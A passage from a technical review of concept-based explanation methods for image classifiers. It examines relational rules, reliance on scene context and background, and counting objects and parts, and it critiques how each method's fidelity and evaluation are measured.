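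The clearest test case is the Picasso dataset, which Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid built for an earlier explainer in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021). They covered the facial area in photographs with a skin-like texture, then pasted on eyes, a nose and a mouth, either in the correct places or mixed up. Both classes contain the same kinds of parts, so a plain list of parts can't separate them. The other tasks in the CoReX experiments were telling teapots from vases, male from female faces (the Adience dataset) and tumours from other colon tissue (PathMNIST).

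### High fidelity, uneven masking results

CoReX's fidelity ranged from 0.986 to 1.000. It was lowest on the Picasso training images, where the rules disagreed with the network on about 7 of 500 images.

These figures are less impressive than they seem. The number of concepts in the rules differs between the training and test images (44 and 31 for Picasso), which implies that Finzel and colleagues learned a separate set of rules for each. If so, fidelity measures agreement on the same images the rules came from. Such agreement is easy to reach because when no general rule covers an image, Aleph can add that image to the theory as a special case. The facts also contain information about the answer, since the relevance maps start from the network's score for the class.

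Finzel and colleagues therefore tested the network directly by switching off filters. In one condition they switched off only the filters below the relevance threshold, and in the other they also switched off those named in the rules. The table shows the network's F1 score for five of the ten experiments.

| Images | Fidelity | F1, irrelevant filters off | F1, rule filters also off |
|---|---|---|---|
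| Picasso, training | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Picasso, test | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Adience (female), test | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots against vases, training | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PathMNIST, test | 0.998 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The network clearly needs the rule concepts for the Picasso faces. Even the 0.669 on test images is no better than guessing, because calling every image a correct face would give 0.667 on a balanced set. However, Finzel and colleagues didn't run a control that switched off an equal number of relevant filters that appear in no rule, so part of the drop could come from losing any 30 or 40 useful filters.

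For teapots and vases, the rules agreed with the network on 99.7% of images, but switching off all ten concepts in the rules changed nothing. The network could evidently recognise these teapots without them. The result for tissue slides is the same. High fidelity is therefore poor evidence that the network depends on the concepts in a rule, let alone on the relation between them.

### Four bird experts

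Finzel and colleagues evaluated whether experts find such explanations useful. They trained classifiers on pairs of sparrow species and pairs of blackbird species from CUB. Four people with experience in birding or bird photography ranked four items for each bird by how useful they were for telling the species apart: a heatmap, a verbal rule, the two combined, and an official description of the species. They ranked the combined explanations and the official descriptions above the heatmaps and the verbal rules.

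The raters agreed reasonably well about the sparrows, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the alpha for the blackbirds was only 0.18. People's preference for the combined explanation is not surprising, since it also contained everything in the heatmap and the rule. The study had no version that named the concepts but left out their relations, so people may have preferred having names and pictures together. The rankings also cannot show whether an explanation is true of the classifier, because a rule that matches a field guide would look useful even if the network did not use it.

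### When the relation belongs to the surrogate

Suppose a network classifies an object as a teapot whenever it has a spout and a handle, wherever they are. A dataset contains vases, none of which has both parts, and 100 teapots, 60 with the spout on the right and 40 with it on the left. The rules "spout right of handle" and "spout left of handle" together cover all the teapots and no vases, so their fidelity is 1, although the network ignores the arrangement. This can happen with any relation, because "A is right of B" implies that A and B are both present. One safeguard would be to learn a second set of rules based only on which parts are present. If its fidelity is equally high, there is no reason to believe that the network uses the relations.

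*GFGE* (2026), a framework for classifying explanation methods, distinguishes two kinds of rules that can look identical when written out. A surrogate's rules come from analyzing another model's inputs and outputs, whereas a rule list that makes the prediction itself shows the rule it used. The framework also requires separate evidence for the meaning of a concept and the fidelity of a prediction.

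CoReX shows that different sets of rules can match a network's behaviour about equally well. One rule for the Adience faces relied on an artefact at the border of the picture. Finzel and colleagues forbade Aleph from using it and ran the program again. The new rules used other concepts and relations but still covered all the earlier examples except the picture with the artefact. The researchers present this as a way for users to correct an explanation. It is convenient, but how well the rules match the network can't be the reason to prefer either set.

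A subtler risk with the Picasso faces is that a spatial rule could misdescribe how the network classifies them. Both classes have the same parts, so the network must use some information about layout. But the dataset consists of frontal faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in fairly standard places, and the final layers of the network, a VGG-16, have a separate weight for every position. The network could therefore check only for mouth-like features in the lower part of the image. A rule such as "mouth below nose" would then agree with the network on nearly every image, even though the network never compares the two parts.

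### Rules that make the prediction

The objection is much weaker if the classifier has to use the relation. *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) extends concept bottlenecks to relations between two or more things. An ordinary bottleneck model scores concepts such as "large" for one input at a time. The relational model can also score "X is larger than Y" and "X lies directly on Y", and it predicts the answer from these scores.

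One of their tasks is based on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on a peg. A disk is in the right place if the disk below it is larger and the disk above it is smaller. The model learned this rule for a disk v, with two other disks u₁ and u₂:

correct(v) if u₁ is on v, v is on u₂, v is larger than u₁, u₂ is larger than v, and u₂ is larger than u₁

The model tries every choice of u₁ and u₂ and keeps the highest score, which corresponds to "there exist two disks such that". Suppose disk B lies between a small disk A and a large disk C. With u₁ = A and u₂ = C, the five concept scores might be 0.95, 0.90, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.98. If fuzzy logic treats "and" as a minimum, the rule scores 0.90. With u₁ = C and u₂ = A, the score for "C is on B" might be 0.02, so the rule scores at most 0.02. The maximum is 0.90, and the explanation can include the two disks that produced it.

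The version with learned rules reached an ROC-AUC of 99.99 on Hanoi and 98.77 on rock-paper-scissors, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Ordinary bottleneck models scored between 51 and 64. They were poorly suited to these tasks because they processed one disk or one hand at a time. A fairer comparison is a bottleneck that receives the facts about all the objects in one list. It scored 82.9 on Hanoi and 50.7 on rock-paper-scissors. Its linear last layer partly explains the low rock-paper-scissors score, since a relational model with a linear last layer also scored only 51.0.

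The relational models also worked on taller towers. After training on three disks, they still scored about 85 with seven, while the model with the long list failed with even one extra disk. In another test, the researchers corrupted the inputs until about half of the concepts were wrong. Correcting the concepts and the rules by hand brought the rule-learning version back from near chance to 100 on both tasks. Correct concepts didn't help the ordinary models on rock-paper-scissors, because a player's own hand doesn't determine who wins.

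Very little of this evidence comes from natural photographs. A plotting program drew the Hanoi disks. The rock-paper-scissors task does use photographs of hands, but the researchers paired them at random, and the relation between the hands is not spatial. The remaining datasets are graphs of citations, countries and general facts. The model receives each disk or hand as a separate object, so it never has to find the objects in a scene.

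The rules themselves also need checking, because a rule can contribute to a prediction without being a sensible explanation of it. A neural module generates the rules from richer representations of the concepts, so unnamed information can influence which rule the model uses. As printed, one of the two example rules for Hanoi can't be true of any tower, because it requires two disks each to lie directly on the other and a disk to be both larger and smaller than another.

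Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *CRISP*, bring built-in relations to ordinary image classification. Their network learns a set of visual parts without part labels and estimates a location for each. It then scores relations between them with formulas such as

near(i, j) = exp(−d_ij² / 2ρ²)

above(i, j) = sigmoid(κ (y_j − y_i − m))

Here d_ij is the distance between the two parts, y is the vertical position measured from the top, and the network learns the tolerance ρ, the sharpness κ and the margin m. Similar formulas cover "left of", alignment and containment, and two others score the angles among three parts. For each class, the network learns a small set of weights for particular relations between particular parts.

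Unlike any weighted sum of positions, the "near" formula can distinguish adjacent parts from parts farther apart in the earlier example of a nose and a mouth in a row of four places. With ρ = 1, it gives 0.61 when they are next to each other, whether at places 1 and 2 or at 4 and 3, and 0.14 when they are two places apart.

CRISP improved on previous methods by 7.9 percentage points on CUB-DG, which tests recognition of bird species in a visual domain that was absent from training. On DomainBed, a broader set of such tests, it gained 1.2 points with a ResNet-50 and 0.4 with a vision transformer. Nguyen and Nguyen also report that the relation-scoring layer consistently helps. CRISP's explanations are incomplete, though, because the parts have no names and the class score depends on how the parts look as well as on their relations. Ramachandram, whose bird classifier has named parts, suggests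 pairwise location terms as a next step.

### Relations between labels

In the titles of concept bottleneck papers, "relation" often means a link between concept labels rather than a spatial relation. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) models three such links: two concepts tend to occur together, one implies the other, or they exclude each other. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu et al.) learns a hidden graph that connects related concepts. In either model, "black wings" could support "black tail", but the link would not describe where the wings and tail are.

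ReCBM uses its relations to correct unreliable concept scores. It estimates how uncertain each score is and moves the uncertain ones towards the values that related, more reliable concepts support. Sui and colleagues tested this on CUB, on images of white blood cells and on synthetic data. When they reversed half of the concept predictions for the blood cells, ReCBM still classified 76.0% of the images correctly, compared with 13.9% without any of the three relations. However, the test marked every reversed concept as completely uncertain, which gave the model information it may lack in practice, where a wrong score can have high confidence.

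The repair makes classification more robust but changes what a concept score means. If a crow faces away from the camera, the model may give "black belly" a high score because the wings are black. This is a reasonable guess about the bird, but a user who reads the score as a description of the picture would think the belly was visible. Sui and colleagues' relations can't express a swapped nose and mouth either, since the normal face and the swapped one have the same labels.

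### Relations in words

Large vision-language models can write relations down without a fixed vocabulary. In *Relational Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026) ask such a model to look at an image and a question and produce up to five triplets, each with an importance score. For a question about the food on a plate near a fork, they included "pancake, is located near, fork" and "pancake, is on, plate". The same model then answers the question from the triplets without seeing the image. It computes a separate prediction from each triplet r_k and combines them:

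p(answer) ∝ product over k of p(answer | r_k, question)^(s_k)

The weights s_k are the importance scores rescaled to add up to 1. The rescaling makes the weights very similar. Scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 become 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32.

The table shows the accuracy of three open models on GQA, a set of questions about images that often involve relations. The plain concept lists also had to support the answer without the image.

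| Model | Direct answer from the image | Concept list | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.7% | 46.7% | 55.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 44.2% | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.4% | 45.8% | 48.0% |

Triplets did better than concept lists for every model but worse than direct answers. The improvement doesn't all come from relations, because the two methods also combine their evidence differently. When Yamaguchi and Nishida changed only the format and combined the evidence the same way, accuracy was 53% with triplets and 49% with concept lists, a difference of four questions out of 100.

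Qwen's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 12.4% when the triplets were replaced with triplets from other examples. The answer clearly depends on the content of the triplets, but not necessarily on the relation, because a random triplet also has different objects. In the pancake example, the word "pancake" alone answers the question. A sharper test would keep the objects and change only the relation, for example from "on" to "under", or swap the subject and the object.

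The way the method combines triplets also limits its use of relations. It makes a separate prediction from each triplet and multiplies the predictions, which amounts to adding up evidence, much like adding up concept scores. If one triplet places the pancake on a plate and another places the plate near the fork, no single prediction uses both facts. This may be why accuracy rose from 53% to 59% when the model received all the triplets together, although the sample was again only 100 questions. Yamaguchi and Nishida prefer separate predictions because they make each triplet's contribution explicit.

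### Moving parts without removing them

In VRX and CoReX, the explainer computes spatial relations from the locations of segments or polygons, but the classifier may not have computed any such relations. Researchers usually test an explanation by removing something, which can't show whether the classifier used the relation. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), for example, accepts an image region as the meaning of an internal feature only if removing the region switches the feature off. This is a sensible test for a single concept. But if an explanation includes "spout right of handle", masking the spout removes both the part and the relation, and the class score could fall because of either.

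A better test is to move the parts while keeping them all in the picture. The table shows how the score for "face" should respond in three simplified networks. One compares the positions of the nose and mouth, one only checks that both are present, and one requires each to be at a fixed place in the frame.

| Edit | Compares positions | Checks presence | Expects fixed places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut out the nose and paste it back | high | high | high |
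| Mask the nose | low | low | low |
| Swap the nose and mouth | low | high | low |
| Shift the whole face | high | high | low |

Masking gives the same result for all three networks. Swapping identifies the one that checks only presence, and shifting the face separates the other two. Pasting the nose back in its original place controls for the visible edges of the cut, since such edges lowered accuracy considerably in the experiments with shuffled patches. The researcher should also check that the network still detects the nose after the move, because the network's activations depend on the nose's surroundings. An explanation passes if its relation score falls on the same images as the network's own score, and by about as much.

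Moving the fire engine's wheels to the sky was a test of this kind, but it used only two examples and didn't include a comparison with Xception's scores. The Picasso dataset comes closer in one respect. VGG-16 scored 0.992 on faces whose parts were all present, so its output must depend on their layout. But Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid built the faces to train a network on this distinction, and the result doesn't extend to networks trained on ordinary photographs. It also doesn't show which relation the network uses. Finzel and colleagues ask for more datasets in which the class depends on the relations between concepts, not just on their presence.

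Visual anagrams already satisfy the main requirement, since both pictures in a pair contain the same pieces. Doshi and colleagues used them to test classifiers without an explainer, but one could run a relational explainer on the same pictures. The explainer should give relations more weight for a model with a high configural shape score than for one with a low score. BagNet would be a useful negative control. It can't compare parts further apart than the width of its 33-pixel squares, so if an explainer attributes BagNet's recognition of a large teapot to the spout being right of the handle, the relation must come from the explainer.

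## Scene context and background

Scene context is everything in an image outside the object that the model has to classify, including the background, other objects and the lighting. A classifier can use this context as evidence. For example, it can use a table as evidence for a teapot, because teapots usually stand on tables. Concept vocabularies such as Broden include many words for scene context. But a user who reads "snow" in the explanation for a husky learns what surrounds the dog but not how the snow affected the decision.

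### Co-occurrence, position and scale

*Scene Perception* (Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz, 1982) lists five relations that normally hold between an object and its scene: the object rests on something, hides what is behind it, is likely to occur there, is in a usual place, and has a usual size relative to other things. People who briefly saw line drawings were worse at detecting objects that violated one or more of these relations. Galleguillos and Belongie (2010) kept the last three of these relations for computer vision in *Context Based Object Categorization*.

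The simplest kind of scene context is co-occurrence, meaning which objects appear together. A blurred flat object in an office with a monitor and a mouse is probably a keyboard. Position also helps identify objects, since a dark shape on a road is more likely to be a car than the same shape above the rooftops. Scale, or relative size, helps too, since a car smaller than the cup beside it must be a toy.

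A weighted sum of pooled concept scores can use co-occurrence, because "monitor" adds to the score for "keyboard". Position and scale are relations between two things, so they cause the same problem as the nose and the mouth. Some researchers use "context" more broadly. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, includes the object's own parts in local context.

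### How a classifier comes to use its surroundings

Suppose grass appears in 90% of the training photographs of cows but only 20% of those of camels. Grass then multiplies the odds of "cow" against "camel" by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, even if the animal is too blurred to identify. Ordinary training rewards correct labels whether the evidence comes from grass or horns.

The usual architectures don't prevent this either. If a network averages its last layer over positions, the average includes the grass as well as the cow. Wide receptive fields and attention also carry information about the grass into the activations on the cow. They can also carry information about the cow into the activations on the grass, as in DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts.

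### The background swaps of 2020

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured the effect by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, and called the result ImageNet-9. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks. Random guessing would give 11.1%.

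| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

For the background-only images, the researchers covered the object's bounding box with strips of the surrounding background. The difference between the last two rows, 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second, is the fair measure of reliance on background. Comparing the last row with the original photographs would give about 20 points for both networks, but much of that difference comes from cutting and pasting. The researchers couldn't fully explain why training on all of ImageNet made the network less dependent on backgrounds. Finer classes or more images of the same classes helped only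 slightly.

Their most quoted result is that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst case over many backgrounds, not a typical error rate, although a single insect background caused one network to misclassify 52% of the objects that weren't insects. They also report that a network needed the background for 35% of images. This figure counts every photograph that the network classified correctly as a whole but misclassified after the object was pasted onto a random background, so it includes errors caused by the pasting itself.

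The background-only images also leaked some information about object size. A network trained only on objects against plain black still classified 23% of these images correctly. The researchers attribute this to the covered box, which was still recognisable and showed how large the object had been.

Training on random backgrounds was the most effective remedy. It raised accuracy on randomly recombined images by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

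### Measurements on current models

Researchers still use ImageNet-9. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), for example, introduces an image encoder that lost less accuracy when ImageNet-9 swapped the backgrounds than the encoders it was compared with. But the test only distinguishes between right and wrong backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) used a graded scale instead in *How Far Is Too Far?*. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes and inserted objects from 918 classes. They measured how far an object is from a background by comparing ten classifiers' final-layer weights for the object's class with their weights for the class originally photographed there.

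All 35 models tested, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, became less accurate as this distance grew. They lost between 9 and 19 points from the most similar pairs to the least similar. Given only the backgrounds, six representative models reached 13.3% accuracy across about a thousand classes. The decline also appeared when distance was measured with separately trained image encoders, but distances between the class names in CLIP's text encoder or in the dictionary WordNet gave quite different curves. Some backgrounds, especially those showing human environments, helped more as the mismatch grew, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

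They also computed a class prediction from each patch in one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In some of its errors, many patches predicted the correct object but the final answer was wrong. The correct class was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A heatmap of the object concept would correctly show that the model had represented the object, but it would explain the wrong answer poorly. A re-ranking rule based on the patches raised accuracy by 5.7 points, though the researchers chose its settings on the same images. Most of the decline, however, came from images in which few patches predicted the object.

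Vision-language models can report objects that are absent. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. The measure is

context reliance = P(wrong answer about the erased object) − P(wrong answer about the unrelated object)

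Subtracting the control matters because some models answer yes to almost any question. Among 18 models, those with higher context reliance also reported absent objects more often in unedited COCO photographs, even after the researchers accounted for each model's general tendency to answer yes.

The effect of the background varies between vision-language models. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA named 71% of objects correctly without the background and 62% with it, while the background helped InternVL. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that removing the background helps when the object is clear, but that models use cues from it when something covers the object. Blurring the background worked best overall. Removing the background still leaves some contextual information, since LLaVA could name the exact scene from a single object 58.6%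 of the time.

Background can also change a model's confidence, which an explanation of the predicted class alone may miss. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied CLIP and SigLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs land birds and water birds with backgrounds of either kind. They measured confidence as the gap between the top two class scores, and found that swapping the background behind the same bird changed this gap. This matters if a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. When the threshold was set so that the models answered about 80% of images, the answer rate for the lowest combination of bird and background was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate.

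### What concept methods do with the surroundings

Methods that search for concepts in image segments can easily return background, as ACE did for ambulances before VRX added its foreground filter. The classifier may use the background, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. Filtering out background in advance makes the explanation tidier but may remove concepts the classifier relies on.

A concept's name can also absorb its usual setting. Yoshai and Shaked (2026), in *CAPTOR*, name image patches by counting caption words, without a text encoder. They cluster DINOv2's patches into "visual words", groups of patches that look alike to the encoder. The link between a caption term t and a visual word k is

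link(t, k) = (mean share of k in images that mention t − mean share of k in the others) / standard deviation of the share of k

They then divide this by the level that shuffled captions produce. If photographs of skis nearly always contain snow, the visual words for snow become strongly linked to "skis". CAPTOR therefore labels snow as "skis" and water as "surfboard", even far from any skis or surfboards. It also labels objects as their surroundings, assigning "dining table" to 60% of the image cells that show cups.

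To reduce the problem, Yoshai and Shaked estimate all terms together. Suppose table surfaces fill 30% of every image whose caption mentions a dining table and 2% of the rest, and three quarters of the captions that mention a bottle also mention a dining table. Images with "bottle" in the caption then contain 23% table surface on average, so counting each term separately links "bottle" to tables. The joint estimate assigns the 28-point difference between the two groups of images to "dining table" and nothing to "bottle". On COCO photographs, the correction raised the share of correctly named microwave cells from 25% to 34% but slightly lowered the overall score. The correction also depends on captions that mention the setting. If people write "a man on skis" and leave out the snow, the method cannot assign the snow to another term.

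CAPTOR is meant to name patches, not explain decisions, but the same risk applies to explanation methods that learn concepts from whole images. A TCAV vector for "skis" could partly represent snow if all the example pictures come from ski slopes.

Other methods describe the most prominent thing in the picture. For a photograph of a cat, the older method Text-To-Concept translated the classifier's features into CLIP's space and returned "cushions". *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) presents TEXTER, which is meant to avoid this. TEXTER selects the six units that contributed most to the predicted class, synthesizes an image that activates them, and searches for phrases that fit that image. For the cat, it returned "whisker spots".

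"Whisker spots" sounds like a better explanation, but cats often lie on cushions, so a classifier could have learned to use cushions to recognise them. Replacing the cushions in the photograph would test this directly. The main numerical comparison of the explanations favours TEXTER because it measures how well each method's phrases match the synthetic images that TEXTER used to choose its own phrases. Even so, the ResNet-50 scores were close, with 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for Text-To-Concept and 0.205 for phrases picked at random.

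In another example, a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, and TEXTER's explanation was "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". Yamauchi and colleagues infer that the classifier misread twigs in the background as insect limbs. If they are right, the explanation names parts of an animal that isn't in the picture, and the user has to work out that the evidence came from the background. TEXTER draws its phrases from descriptions of the candidate classes, so "twigs" may not have been available.

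A method can also explicitly label a concept as context. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) traces relevance back from the class score to individual filters, much as CoReX does, and uses GPT-4o to name the filters and describe their role. A recognized concept can be the predicted class itself, a part of the object, a "contextual association" (such as snow for a husky) or unrelated. For a photograph of an American chameleon, 21.29% of the relevance went to green leaves and stems, which GPT-4o classified as a contextual association because the species lives among foliage. The percentages for the five listed concepts add up to 100, so this figure is a share of their combined relevance, not of all the evidence.

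The category is useful, but it comes from GPT-4o's general information about chameleons, not from an experiment on the classifier. Kůr and colleagues asked 21 people to rate explanations of eight images. In about two thirds of the answers, participants agreed that the explanation of why a concept was present was useful for understanding the prediction. They could have rated a false explanation just as highly if it named the right habitat. Testing what the leaves contribute to the prediction would require replacing them while keeping the chameleon unchanged.

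### Independent evidence, condition or scale

If replacing the leaves lowers the score, they could have affected it in several ways. Context can be independent evidence that raises the class score whether or not the object is present. It can also affect the score only in combination with another concept. Or the network can use it to estimate the object's size.

The table shows invented scores for the class "car" in three simplified networks.

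| Image | Road as evidence | Road as condition | Road as ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-sized car on a road | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Normal-sized car on plain grey | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Road without a car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain grey without a car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny car on the same road | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Tiny car on plain grey | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three networks give the first image the same score, and removing the road lowers that score by one point in each. An explanation of that photograph alone could therefore list "road: 1" for all of them. Scores on the empty road distinguish the first network from the other two, and scores on the tiny car distinguish those two from each other. The tiny car on grey is a control, because shrinking an object can lower its score on any background.

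The first four images also give a simple measure of how far the effect of the road depends on the car:

interaction = (car on road − car on grey) − (road alone − grey alone)

This is 0 for the first network and 1 for the other two. It should use the scores before they become probabilities, because that conversion can create an interaction between two pieces of evidence that only add up. A weighted sum of "car" and "road" fits the first network perfectly but can't represent the second, which needs a product of the two scores or a composite concept such as "car on road".

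Real networks probably mix these roles. Their accuracy on background-only images shows that backgrounds can act as independent evidence. The earlier experiment also shows this, because switching off misleading dictionary entries, such as the one for bird feeders, improved a model's decisions.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) includes a direct test of conditional responses. The agent, MAIA, is a vision-language model that runs experiments on another network's units by generating and editing images and recording the activations. To check its descriptions against known answers, the researchers built artificial units out of an image-segmentation system. Some units respond to one concept, some respond to either of two, and the conditional ones respond to a concept only if a second one is also in the image.

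A hypothetical unit might respond to dogs only when there is snow. Its most active images would all show dogs in snow, so "dog" and "snow" would both seem like reasonable names, and a heatmap would mark only the dog. MAIA can test for this combination by generating images of a dog on grass, an empty snowfield and a dog in snow, of which only the last should activate the unit. The artificial units are an easy case because their conditions are all-or-nothing, while a real unit might respond half as strongly without snow. Describing a unit also doesn't establish how much the model's final decision depends on that unit.

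### Shortcut or legitimate evidence

Many researchers treat background as a shortcut that training should remove. A classifier that needs grass to recognise a cow will fail when the cow is on a beach. Few people would defend a skin-lesion classifier that responds to a coloured patch stuck next to the lesion.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue that calling these correlations "spurious" ignores how much context contributes to recognition. People also use context, particularly when an object is blurred or partly hidden. Context can help identify fungi, for example, because many species grow only in certain habitats, which the background may show.

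The two sides mostly disagree about whether a correlation will hold where people use the model. Accuracy on an ordinary test set can't show whether it will, because the test photographs contain the same correlations as the training data. A better experiment is to keep the object fixed and change the context, using images from both inside and outside the training distribution.

Janouskova and colleagues compared predictions from the whole photograph with predictions from a crop around the object, which an automatic detector had located. Hard ImageNet consists of classes strongly tied to their backgrounds. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual places and poses, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

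| Test set | ConvNeXt, whole photo | ConvNeXt, crop | SigLIP2, whole photo | SigLIP2, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 77.2% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 74.4% | 57.3% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 60.9% | 64.6% |

ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, is more accurate with the surroundings on Hard ImageNet and less accurate with them on the two unusual sets. Cropping lowers the accuracy of SigLIP2, which was trained on captioned images, on every set except ImageNet-A. The most extreme results came from more specialized data. On fungi, cropping reduced the accuracy of BioCLIP, a model for biology, from 18.6% to 13.6%. Spawrious is a synthetic dataset that ties each dog breed to one kind of background and changes the pairing for the test. On it, a ConvNeXt trained on whole images got 37.9%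 right and one trained on crops got 94.3%.

Cropping removes context, but it also enlarges the object. A standard centre crop, which doesn't search for the object, raised ConvNeXt to 37.5% on ObjectNet, so most of the gain there may have little to do with finding the object and removing its surroundings. On ImageNet-A, the centre crop gained only 3.4 of the 19.6 points. The researchers attribute the losses on Hard ImageNet to the detector, which sometimes found the wrong region.

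The researchers' own solution keeps both predictions, weights each by how clearly the detector found an object, and uses the more confident one. With SigLIP2, this gave 82.4% on ImageNet and 65.9% on ImageNet-A, slightly better than either view alone. A user can also see whether the answer came from the crop or the whole photograph, though the whole photograph contains the object too.

If a developer has to choose one view, the choice depends on how often the context will mislead. Suppose the surroundings add h points of accuracy on typical images and cost m points on misleading ones, and a share p of the images are misleading. The whole photograph is better on average if

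(1 − p) h > p m, or p < h / (h + m)

With Hard ImageNet as the typical case and ImageNet-A as the misleading one, ConvNeXt has h = 4.9 and m = 19.6, so cropping helps overall when more than about 20% of the images are misleading. For SigLIP2, h = 17.1 and m = 3.7, which raises the threshold to about 82%. These figures are rough because the two sets contain different objects and the detector's errors inflate h. Measuring them properly would require the same objects at the same size and position on typical, neutral and misleading backgrounds.

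## Counting objects and parts

Cropping a photograph around its objects removes their surroundings and separates the objects, so they can be counted. The number of objects or parts can determine an image's class. For example, unicycles, bicycles and tricycles all have wheels, so a score for whether a wheel is present can't tell them apart.

### One dog or three

Suppose a detector cuts crops out of a photograph and a concept model scores each crop for "dog". The table shows invented scores and three ways to combine them.

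| Photograph | Score of each crop | Maximum | Sum | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear dog | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Three clear dogs | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Three faint dogs | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 |

The maximum is the same for one clear dog and three clear dogs, so no later step can recover the number from it. The sum differs between these two cases, but it depends on strength as well as number, so three faint dogs can have the same sum as one clear dog. Averaging a concept map over positions mixes number with size, since one large dog can cover as much of the picture as three small ones.

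The count is the number of crops with a nonzero score. It ignores the size of the scores, but its accuracy depends on the crops. If the detector returns two boxes for one dog, the count is two.

### A bottleneck that looks at objects

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) introduced OCB, a concept bottleneck model that works with such crops. A detector proposes boxes, each with a certainty score. OCB discards boxes that are tiny, uncertain or almost as large as the image. It then goes through the rest from most to least certain and drops any box whose overlap (shared area divided by combined area) with an already kept box exceeds 0.5. It keeps at most k boxes.

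The overlap rule removes near-duplicates, but some objects can still appear twice. If the box around a dog's head has a quarter of the area of the box around the whole dog, the overlap is only 0.25. The rule keeps both boxes, and both may score as "dog".

OCB passes each crop, and also the whole image, to SpLiCE, a method that describes CLIP's vector for a picture with a few words from a large general vocabulary. Most concepts therefore score exactly zero. Write c_l(j) for the score of concept l in picture j, where j = 0 is the whole image and j = 1 to k are the crops. Zeros fill the places of any missing crops. The main ways to combine the scores are

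max_l = max over j of c_l(j)

sum_l = sum over j of c_l(j)

count_l = number of j for which c_l(j) is not 0

OCB trains only a linear layer, which computes the class scores from the result. Another tested version joins all the concept scores into one long list. This preserves which object has which concept, but the list grows with every crop.

As written, the formulas include the whole image. If SpLiCE detects a pelican both in the whole image and in its own crop, one pelican is counted twice. The linear layer could correct for this if the whole image always added one to the count, but it doesn't always do so. In one of the researchers' examples, SpLiCE detected a fork and a wine glass only in the crops. Two forks detected only in their crops would get the same count as one pelican detected in both its crop and the whole image.

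### COCOLogic

To test OCB, the researchers built COCOLogic, a dataset of COCO photographs in ten classes. Each class has a logical rule about the labelled objects. The rules use "and", "or", "exactly one", negation and counts. For example, the class "Animal Meets Traffic" requires a horse, cow or sheep together with a car, bus or traffic light. The researchers kept only images that satisfy exactly one of the ten rules.

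Two rules explicitly involve number. "Pair of Pets" requires exactly two of the categories cat, dog and bird, and "Odd Ride Out" requires exactly one of bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus. Both count categories, not objects, so an image of five cats and a bird satisfies "Pair of Pets" but an image of only two cats does not. "Pair of Pets" has only 56 of the roughly 24,500 images, so it hardly affects overall accuracy.

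| Model | Accuracy on COCOLogic |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck on the whole image | 58.8% |
| The same, with as many active concepts as OCB | 60.0% |
| OCB with SAM | 62.4% |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN | 68.8% |

SAM is a general-purpose segmentation model, while Mask R-CNN was trained to detect the same COCO object classes that appear in the rules. OCB uses only the detector's boxes and confidence scores, not its labels. Even so, much of the gain seems to come from choosing boxes around the right kinds of object, because SAM's boxes improved on the equal-capacity bottleneck by only 2.4 points.

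### Did the gain come from number?

The researchers varied the number of crops and the way OCB combines them. These are the results with Mask R-CNN.

| Combination | 1 crop | 3 crops | 10 crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 64.3% | 68.7% | 65.2% |
| Sum | 67.8% | 68.8% | 65.4% |
| Count | 67.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

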